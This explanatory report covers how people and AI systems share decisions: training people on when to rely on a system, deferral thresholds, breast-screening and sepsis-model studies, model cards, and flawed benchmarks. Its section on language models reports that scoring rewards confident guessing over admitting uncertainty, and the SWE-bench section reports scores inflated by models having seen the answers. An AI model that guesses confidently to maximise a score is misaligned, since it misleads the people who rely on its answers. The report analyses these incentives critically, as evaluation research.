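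The method adds regions one at a time and calculates the gain from each, assuming that people already follow the earlier rules. Each region must produce a minimum gain and fall within a set size range. The researchers can also require that the same action be best for most of a region's cases. In one of their tests, a region had to hold between 1 and 20 percent of all cases, and the same action had to be best in at least 80 percent of the region's cases.

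A language model then receives 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside, and tries to describe what sets the first group apart. The algorithm looks for the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model rewrites the description to account for both. In the researchers' example, the region contains empty highways at night. The first description covers highways at night in any weather but doesn't say that they are empty, because image captions mention cars only when they are present. After the algorithm finds a picture of a busy city street, the language model adds that the highway is "clear and uncongested".

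Finally, each region becomes a lesson. The participant judges an example, learns whether she and the system were right, and then reads the description of the region and the instruction. She also sees how accurate people and the system are in that region and can browse more examples. Any lesson she gets wrong comes up again at the end.

The researchers tried the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked at blurred photos taken from cars and said whether there was a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with advice and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model. Whenever a case fell inside a region, some participants also saw the instruction for that region on the screen.

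| Who decides | Traffic images right | Exam questions right |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the system, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the system, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the system, after practice and feedback only | 80.4% | |
| People with the system and on-screen instructions | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with the system, after lessons, and on-screen instructions | 79.9% | 73.7% |

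On the traffic images, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points over using the system without them. The group given lessons was the only one with a statistically significant improvement over that baseline. The lessons also shortened the average decision from 7.8 to 5.9 seconds, so the gain did not come from slower, more careful decisions.

Mozannar and colleagues compared the lessons with practice alone, in which people judged examples and learned the right answers but read no descriptions. Practice alone did not bring a significant improvement, so they conclude that the lessons do more than familiarize people with the task. But people who had the full lessons did only 2.2 points better than people who only practiced, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the full lessons can help, but not how much the written descriptions contributed.

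Everyone, including the people without lessons, had read a card that gave the average accuracy of the system and of people, plus the system's accuracy on six kinds of image. Those who had only the card did no better than people working alone. The card's most striking entry was that the system was right on 62 percent of images with one to four traffic lights, against 86 percent of images with none. Participants couldn't use that figure, because they had to know whether an image contained a traffic light to know whether the figure applied, and that was the question they were trying to answer. They could more easily tell that a blurred photo showed a highway at night. The card also gave only the system's accuracy on each kind of image, whereas the lessons gave people's accuracy too.

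On the exam questions, the lessons had no effect, even though the researchers had deliberately included five subjects in which the model was much worse than its average. People working alone got only about half the questions right, so they had less to gain from ignoring the model when a lesson advised it. The model's explanations also often included a statement that it couldn't answer, for example because a question didn't specify which president, and this warned people without any training. On-screen instructions alone may have done harm. With them, accuracy was about five points lower and people took six seconds longer per question, though after correction for the number of comparisons, the drop in accuracy could be due to chance.

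The rules themselves also limited how accurate people could be on the traffic images. The researchers separately calculated that someone who followed ten such rules exactly, and chose at random elsewhere whether to use the system's answer, would be right about 82 percent of the time. People were already close to that after the lessons, so better teaching could add little unless the algorithm found better regions.

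IntegrAI may well have missed some of the system's weak spots. The researchers tested it on data in which they had created the strengths and weaknesses, so they knew the true regions. They measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what random grouping would produce. IntegrAI scored between 0.02 and 0.17 on three datasets. By this and a second measure, it mostly did better than three rival methods, but all four recovered the true regions poorly. A region can be useful without matching the true one if it contains enough cases where people should change what they do. But a hospital couldn't assume that a list produced this way included all of its software's weak spots.

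### Warnings about unfamiliar and distorted images

A system's weakness is harder to describe when it comes from distribution shift, a difference between the cases the system was trained on and those it is now used for. Nobody can list every kind of unfamiliar image in advance, but a developer can have the software measure how unfamiliar each image is, or show users the kind of change that leads to errors. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* used both methods in an online experiment with 418 people in the UK, chosen to reflect the population by sex, age and region.

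Participants saw 15 skin lesions and the predictions of an AI system that distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from ordinary moles. Each prediction came with a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of melanoma and a map of the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. A second score, for reliability, measured how closely the system's processing of the image matched its processing of similar training images. A low reliability score was a reason for caution even if the melanoma score seemed decisive. In one of the researchers' examples, the melanoma score was 98 but the reliability score was only 11.

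The researchers introduced the system differently to five groups. One group saw no example predictions. A second saw two confident predictions, a third saw two unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth saw one of each and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or changing the brightness of an image could greatly alter the prediction for the same lesion. For each of the 15 cases, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy. The tenth of participants with the best estimates could earn a bonus, which gave all participants a reason to judge carefully but no reason to report high or low trust.

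Only the demonstration made a reliable difference, and only to ratings of individual cases. People who had seen it differed from people who had seen no examples in how closely their ratings matched the system's performance. This difference appeared in three of six analyses for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy, depending on how performance was measured. In a questionnaire about the system as a whole, the differences disappeared once the researchers accounted for how readily each person trusts AI systems in general. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference.

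The cases mattered more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the system did better on some sets than on others. On average across the six measures, the sets explained about 31 percent of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the system's performance, and the introductions explained about another 3 percent. The researchers infer that people noticed how good the predictions in their set were.

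Some of that 31 percent, however, may come from the way calibration is calculated. If everyone gave the system a trust rating of 70 regardless of how well it performed, they would be 10 points off with a set on which it scored 80 percent and 20 points off with one on which it scored 50. The set would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed a difference in performance. The trust ratings themselves are better evidence. The sets explained 6.4 percent of the variation in trust and the introductions another 5.4 percent, a much smaller gap than for calibration.

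Participants' trust also didn't become better calibrated as they went through the cases. They had little chance to learn, because only the researchers knew which lesions were melanomas. The three ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.93, so people may not have distinguished between trusting a prediction and thinking it accurate.

The experiment measured judgements rather than decisions, since nobody had to choose between following a prediction and seeing a doctor. A person with no medical training also can't assess the lesion herself when she doubts the system. A warning about blur could still be useful to her, because she can see that her photo is blurred and take another one. She can't learn from a low reliability score what is wrong with the picture, but the score could be a reason to have a doctor look at the lesion.

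## Systems that hand difficult cases to people

A hospital can also use the software's confidence score to determine who reads each image. The software answers when the score is above a threshold and otherwise gives no answer, leaving the image to the doctor. Engineers call this abstention. Unlike a block on portable images, abstention restricts use one case at a time, so nobody has to list in advance the kinds of images the software reads poorly.

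### Choosing the threshold

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, trace the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a classifier should refuse to answer. Chow's rule compares two costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs w and handing over a case costs d. If the software has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × w. It should answer when this is less than d, which means when

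p > 1 − d/w.

If a wrong reading is ten times as bad as taking up the doctor's time, the threshold is 90 percent. The rule assumes the scores are accurate. If they are, no other way of choosing the same number of cases to answer would leave fewer expected errors among them.

Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate on the answered cases, but it also lowers coverage, the share of cases the software answers. Engineers plot error against coverage as a curve. Suppose the X-ray software is wrong on 10 of 100 images if it answers them all. If it answers only the easiest 80, it is wrong on 2 of them, an error rate of 2.5 percent. The rate falls only because the software hands over the other 20 images, 8 of which it would have gotten wrong. The benefit depends on how well the doctor reads those 20.

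| Doctor's accuracy on the 20 images | Her errors | Software's errors on the other 80 | Total errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 12 |

If she is right on fewer than 12 of the 20, the handover does harm. That could happen even if she reads 85 percent of all images correctly, because images that are hard for the software may be hard for her too.

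### Taking the person's ability into account

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every handover. In learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2017, whether to hand over a case also depends on how likely the person is to get it right. The example below has equal numbers of four kinds of image and uses a plain threshold of 80 percent.

| Kind of image | Software is right | Doctor is right | Plain threshold | Learning to defer |
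|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 90% | Software | Software |
| Patient with earlier surgery | 90% | 97% | Software | Doctor |
| Patient with a pacemaker | 70% | 90% | Doctor | Doctor |
| Blurred | 70% | 55% | Doctor | Software |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 83% | 83.25% | 88.75% |

The plain threshold hardly improves on the doctor alone. It gives her blurred images that the software reads better than she does, and keeps images that she would have read better. Learning to defer avoids both mistakes, but it needs records of how people performed on similar cases.

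A hospital often can't retrain the software it buys. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents CoDoC, a separate program that needs only confidence scores from the software. CoDoC learns from past cases, each with a score, the true diagnosis and the clinicians' verdict. For each score, it estimates how often the software and the clinicians are right about patients with the disease and about patients without it. The hospital chooses how much weight to give each group. CoDoC then hands clinicians the cases at scores where their weighted result is better than the software's.

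A single unusual patient could change the result of that comparison when there are few past cases, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Dvijotham and colleagues compared this method with searching for the cut-offs that had worked best in past cases. The two did almost equally well with plenty of data, and CoDoC did better when data was scarce.

CoDoC can't distinguish two images with the same score. In the example, it would send both pacemaker and blurred images to the doctor, because she is right on 72.5 percent of them on average and the software is right on 70 percent. It would still learn to send her the images with a 90 percent score. Overall accuracy would be 85 percent, higher than with the plain threshold but lower than with the full method.

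### Simulations with stored images

Breast screening is a good place to try systems that hand difficult cases to people, because radiologists read large numbers of mammograms and most show no cancer. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either sees something suspicious, a group decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a system with two thresholds. The system labelled examinations below the lower threshold normal and warned of cancer for those above the upper one. It left the rest to the radiologist without showing her its prediction. The researchers tested it on stored mammograms from two screening sites not used to develop it, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. The table shows the results for one setting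 of the upper threshold and four settings of the lower one.

| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Examinations the system correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | |
| System alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Both, system clears most | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, system clears fewer | 88.4% | 95.0% | 63.0% |
| Both, fewer still | 89.3% | 94.4% | 53.1% |
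| Both, system clears fewest | 89.6% | 94.0% | 44.5% |

As the system clears fewer examinations, it and the radiologist together find more cancers but also raise more false alarms. The system alone was less accurate than the radiologist, but it improved her results because it was more accurate than she was on the examinations where its confidence was high.

These figures assume that the radiologist accepts every confident prediction. The data also included only cancers that screening had found, so the 87.2 percent is one radiologist's share of the cancers found through double reading. A cancer that both readers missed doesn't lower the score of the radiologist or the system, and the system would get no credit for finding it. Vara, the company behind the system, funded the study.

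Dvijotham and colleagues simulated CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women. They followed the women for 39 months, so the data include cancers that screening had missed. Double reading had found 67.6 percent of cancers and cleared 96.1 percent of healthy women. CoDoC, which handed cases to the same double-reading process, found 68.3 percent of cancers and cleared 96.9 percent of healthy women, while human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The researchers report 25 percent fewer false positives, but the two clearance rates imply a drop of about 20 percent.

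They also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, on records from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. It reduced false alarms for three of the systems but didn't help the two most accurate ones. The researchers then let CoDoC hand over cases in up to ten separate ranges of scores and gave it an unfair advantage by training it directly on the test cases. It still barely improved on those two systems. Both were much better than the radiologists, and the researchers couldn't use their scores to identify a group of cases that the radiologists read better. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before setting up handovers.

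### Results with real patients

Vara's system then went into use in the German screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of the system that covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

The system tagged 57 percent of examinations as normal, but radiologists could still read those and disagree. If a radiologist judged an examination normal and the system rated it highly suspicious, a warning prompted the radiologist to look again. The system gave advice on the cases where it was confident, and radiologists made all final decisions. The table compares women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the system with women for whom neither did, after statistical adjustment.

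| Per 1,000 women | With the system | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Invasive cancers | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Women recalled | 37.4 | 38.3 |

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. Finding more of these could prevent later disease or lead to needless treatment, and only follow-up can show which. The difference in the number of invasive cancers could be due to chance.

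Radiologists chose when to use the system, and some used it for examinations tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest. The researchers hadn't expected this and had to adjust their analysis. Before the adjustment, the recall rate was higher with the system than without it (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), so the conclusion that the system didn't increase recalls depends on the adjustment. The researchers also tested the adjusted analysis on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect on cancer detection. The analysis found almost no effect, but the margin of error was about 10 percent in either direction.

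Leibig and colleagues assumed in their simulation that radiologists would accept every warning, but in PRAIM radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 they saw. The accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected warnings were correct.

Radiologists also overruled some of the "normal" tags, recalling 1,905 women and finding 20 cancers. That is one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with about one for every seven among all recalls in the group that used the system. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, recalls would have been 15 percent lower than without the system, and detection would still have been almost 17 percent higher. But this is another simulation, and screening would have missed the cancers in those 20 women.

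The MASAI trial in Sweden assigned women to the two groups at random, so radiologists could not choose their cases. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's results for interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. According to Lund University, the AI system's risk scores determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the system marked suspicious areas for them.

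The trial had 105,934 participants. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 1.76 with ordinary double reading (HealthDay, 2026), which shows that the system was not meaningfully worse, but not that it was better. Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers with the system and 73.8 percent without it, and cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). This is the strongest evidence that a system can safely direct radiologists' effort towards riskier cases. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test letting the system decide alone. The trial also can't separate the effect of the system choosing the number of readers from the effect of it marking suspicious areas.

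### What to tell the person who takes over

Simulations usually assume that people read an image handed over by a model as they would have read it without the model. Bondi and colleagues tested this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. A model judged whether each picture contained an animal and handed over about 1 percent of them. The researchers recruited 198 people online and gave each 80 of these difficult pictures, chosen so that the model was right on half. Participants saw each picture with a message that the model had handed it over, with the model's prediction, with both or with neither.

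| Share of pictures judged correctly | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the model had handed over | 61.9% | About 59% |
| Not told | 58.4% | About 56% |

(The two rounded figures follow from averages in the paper.)

Telling people that the model had handed a picture over to them made them more accurate. Bondi and colleagues think participants expected a difficult picture and concentrated harder, but they didn't measure effort. Showing people the model's prediction made them less accurate overall. Accuracy fell by 8.7 points when the prediction was wrong and came without a handover message, and rose by 5.1 points when the prediction was right. People already tended to agree with the model where it was right, so correct predictions could improve fewer answers.

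A hospital could therefore tell the doctor that the software has abstained without showing her its uncertain prediction. However, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, clinicians who knew that a system had abstained missed more cases, perhaps because they took the missing output as a sign that nothing was wrong. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their results to hold for every task or level of expertise, so a hospital would have to test its message on its own staff.

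The experiment also supports the objection that the cases left over are hard for people too. When participants saw no prediction, they were right on 66 percent of the pictures the model had got right but only about 51 percent of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing. The model was right on 58 percent of all the pictures it would hand over in practice. With that mix of correct and incorrect predictions, participants would have been right on about 60 percent, so handing the pictures over would have improved accuracy very little. Past records had looked far more promising because individual volunteers were right on 96 percent of pictures in general.

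### Language models and the reward for guessing

A language model can abstain by answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

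Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but judging by its grading guide, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. Developers who adjust their models to do well on such tests would be teaching them to guess. The researchers argue that adding a few tests for false statements wouldn't change this as long as the main rankings reward guessing.

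They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam. A target of 50 percent means a penalty of 1 point, and a target of 90 percent a penalty of 9. For 75 percent the penalty is 3 (the paper says 2, which is a slip).

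Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, one guesses and is right a fifth of the time, while the other abstains.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Usual score | Score with a 75% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 4 |
| Abstains | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |

The usual score ranks the guesser first, although someone who relied on the guesser would get 24 wrong answers. Because the question states the target, testers can also vary it and check whether a model abstains more as the penalty rises.

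Kalai and colleagues' argument shows which behaviour earns the most points. They didn't measure how many of today's false answers come from this incentive, or run an experiment in which new scoring made a model more honest. They also trace some errors to the first stage of training, when a model learns patterns from a large body of text. A fact that appears only once in that text, such as an obscure person's birthday, follows no pattern the model could use to work it out. Better scoring could make "I don't know" the better response in such cases, even though the model would still lack the fact.

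*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) concerns training models to choose between answering and abstaining, and *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examines models' internals to find out why they answer when they should abstain. ConfidenceBench, the test described earlier, penalises wrong answers more when they are given confidently. But Kalai and colleagues wanted the scoring of the best-known benchmarks to change, and neither new training methods nor another specialised test changes it.

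### Confident errors and lost practice

Abstention protects people only from errors that a system makes with low confidence, not from confident mistakes on unfamiliar images, such as those Harris and colleagues described. A threshold can also become wrong when a system moves to a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how Google's mammography system ran at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service without influencing care. The examinations there differed enough from earlier ones that the threshold had to change.

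Dvijotham and colleagues tested their method, CoDoC, on American women from a population that was not in the mammography system's training data. The system was less accurate for these women. After the researchers used 8,783 local examinations to train CoDoC when to hand cases to radiologists, the combination found 56.9 percent of cancers, compared with 50 percent for radiologists alone and 48.3 percent for the system alone, with similar rates of false alarms. The method can therefore work in a new population, but the hospital needs local cases with known outcomes, and only 139 of the 8,783 examinations showed cancer.

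A handover rule can also be less effective than a simple restriction. Among British women over 70, the system raised more false alarms than the radiologists did. CoDoC had no information about age, but it handed over more of these women's examinations and recovered much of the lost accuracy. It still didn't do better than the radiologists on false alarms. Leaving all women over 70 to a radiologist would have avoided the extra false alarms, but radiologists would have had more examinations to read.

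People get less practice when a system takes over the easy cases, as Bainbridge warned about industrial operators. The screening studies provide little evidence about this effect because radiologists kept reading every mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues also note that their data come from an early period and that radiologists may behave differently once they are used to the system.

If nobody read the examinations tagged normal in PRAIM, those left for radiologists would contain about 14 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6. Seeing cancers more often might help a radiologist stay alert. But she would see far fewer healthy breasts, and she needs to know what those look like to recognise a subtle change. A screening programme could still send her some of the easy examinations and compare her readings with the system's, which would keep her in practice and also catch some of the mistakes the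 system makes with high confidence.

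## Whether published test results hold in use

A hospital that sets a threshold for its software, or blocks it from reading portable images, usually starts from the developer's test results. These show how the software performed on the developer's cases, often with no one using its output. The hospital has to judge how far the results apply to its own patients and staff.

### What a test report should contain

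In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page "model card" with each trained model. They took the idea partly from the datasheets of electronic components, which show how a part performs under different test conditions. They want developers to consider conditions including the people a model is used on, the instruments that capture its input (such as a portable X-ray machine) and the environment. The table applies their main headings to the X-ray software, with invented entries.

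| Heading | Example | What the hospital can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 5,000 adults at two city hospitals | Whether its own patients resemble those in the test |
| Results by condition | 95% right on fixed machines, 65% on portable ones | Where its doctors might do better alone |
| Error types | Misses 10% of collapsed lungs, marks 5% of healthy images | How many misses and false alarms to expect |
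| Uncertainty | 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 57 to 73% | Whether a difference could be due to chance |
| Intended use | Second look after the doctor's own reading | Whether the test fits the way its staff work |
| Excluded uses | Children | Where to block the software from the start |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting four error rates for systems that sort cases into classes. For software that detects collapsed lungs, the false negative rate is the share of collapsed lungs it misses, and the false positive rate is the share of images without a collapsed lung that it marks. The false discovery rate is the share of its marks that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of unmarked images that show a collapsed lung.

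A doctor looking at a mark needs the false discovery rate, the share of marks that are wrong, which depends on how common the condition is. In the earlier example, 1 percent of images showed a collapsed lung and about 85 percent of the marks were wrong. In an emergency department where 10 percent of images show one, about a third of the same software's marks would be wrong. A hospital therefore can't copy this rate from a card, but it can calculate its own from the false negative rate, the false positive rate and how common the condition is among its patients, if the two error rates hold for them.

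Breaking results down by condition leaves fewer cases for each figure. If the software is right on 80 percent of 1,000 images, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 77 to 82 percent. With 40 portable images, the same score has an interval from about 65 to 90 percent. That is too wide to show whether a doctor who is right 75 percent of the time should follow the software. Mitchell and colleagues also want results for combinations, such as age and sex together, which leaves even fewer cases for each figure.

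One of the researchers' two worked examples is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The model wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than people in other groups, and it missed more smiles among men in general. The researchers conclude that it suits tasks where finding a smile matters more than ruling one out, such as picking out happy moments from a photo collection. The card rules out using the model to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photos judged only appearance. It also includes a warning that there are no results by skin type.

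The other example is a model that scores how toxic a comment is. Its first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth did much better. Someone relying on the old card would misjudge the new model, so developers need to update the card with each release. The test sentences were artificial and covered only a narrow range of comments.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card's reliability depends on the people who write it, and they doubt that standard formats could soon prevent misleading cards. They also recommend outside audits. Even an honest card helps only if readers act on it sensibly, and the experiments described earlier give reason to doubt that they will.

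Companies that develop general-purpose models now publish longer documents called system cards, which also cover safeguards and dangerous abilities. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), for example, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Such a finding helps people decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, but a hospital that wants a chatbot to summarise patient notes can't infer from it how often the summaries will be wrong.

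A smile detector has one task, so its developer can test it in a fair range of conditions. A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to test them all this way, so its operator has to find a published test that resembles the intended task, or run one.

### What developers leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they could disclose about their main AI model. The average score was about 41 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

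The companies generally published results of tests for abilities and risks. But they often gave too little detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests, and only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that was trained on the answers can score well on a test without being able to solve new problems of the same kind.

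The average had been 58 the year before, but that fall overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used updated indicators, several of them stricter, and scored a different set of companies. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

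A transparency index score is a poor guide to whether a company's test results are useful to an operator, because companies earn many of the points by disclosing information about training data, computing power and other inputs. A company could raise its score by disclosing its energy use without describing its test methods any more clearly.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of its decisions on medical devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5 percent of the AI devices it reviewed had no report of the study population's demographics, and 91.3 percent had no assessment of bias. The few assessments available mostly covered sex and age. A doctor whose patients are mainly elderly, for example, usually can't learn from these summaries whether the developer tested the software on similar patients.

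Developers may have given the FDA information that a summary omits, so a gap in the summary doesn't prove a gap in testing. But an unpublished result is of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on the software. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found similar gaps in Japan, where the package inserts of approved products lacked detailed validation conditions and results by patient group and by vendor.

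There is even less evidence that patients benefit. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* searched public registries and publications up to December 2025. The search could have missed unregistered studies and manufacturers' internal ones. It also had no comparison group of other devices, so it can't show that AI devices have less evidence of patient benefit than others do.

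### When performance differs between hospitals

Test results may not hold at a new site, even when they are reported completely and honestly. The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

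In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for distinguishing patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. At Michigan the AUC was 0.63, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

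At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, or 67 percent of the total. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Of the 843 patients it caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 flagged stays.

Epic's figure wasn't false, but Epic and the University of Michigan researchers had defined sepsis and its onset differently, as Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Its test therefore measured how well the model predicted cases that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one public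 health authorities use, and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. A hospital that wants the model to catch cases its clinicians miss needs a test like Michigan's.

Later tests produced results similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with more than 900,000 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between results reflected real differences between sites, not chance. Those differences come partly from the patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

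Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The table compares the four systems, each at the threshold that caught 60 percent of its sepsis cases in the study.

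| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold (0 to 100) | AUC | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and this time the AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from Epic's own tests held up fairly well. But hospitals couldn't have used each other's alert thresholds. Michigan had to flag everyone with a score of 14 or more to catch 60 percent of cases, and would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

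The 60 percent figure also leaves out some patients. The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour and had no blood count result yet. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42 percent of cases there.

Staff would also have to handle many false alarms. Finding one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours took 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts for the same patient, but this doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

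Because the hospitals were already using the new version, its alerts may have affected the results. The study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a test for infection, so an alert that prompted those orders could help make an uncertain case count as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. All four systems had also adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study can't show how it performs without that step. The study also didn't measure whether patients lived longer. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients before relying on it. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

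### When the test itself is faulty

A score may also depend on errors in the test. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, has 500 problems from public software projects. A model is given the description of a fault and the code as it was before the repair, and has to write a fix. It passes if the fix satisfies automatic checks that are hidden from the model.

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, using experts to remove unfair problems from an earlier version. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some checks required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name,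 so a working fix could fail. Others tested for features that nobody had asked for.

The audit found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole test. A model that failed these because of their hidden requirements but solved every other problem would score about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left little room to measure progress. The audit covered only problems that were hard for the model, and the rest may contain more flaws.

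Models may also have seen the answers in training, because the software projects are public and developers train on such code. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. For at least some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem's description. Another sign was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software.

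Unfair checks make a model look worse than it is, and prior exposure to the problems makes it look better. An operator can't correct for these faults by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points, because each model may have seen different problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI has an interest in how people judge these tests because its own models take them, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the test "Flawed".

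The replacement had similar flaws. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision judged 200 of the replacement's 731 public problems broken, and a separate review by engineers judged 249 broken. The company withdrew its recommendation. By then the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed some broken problems, since at least 27 percent were broken by either count. Some broken problems are too easy to pass because their checks accept incomplete fixes.

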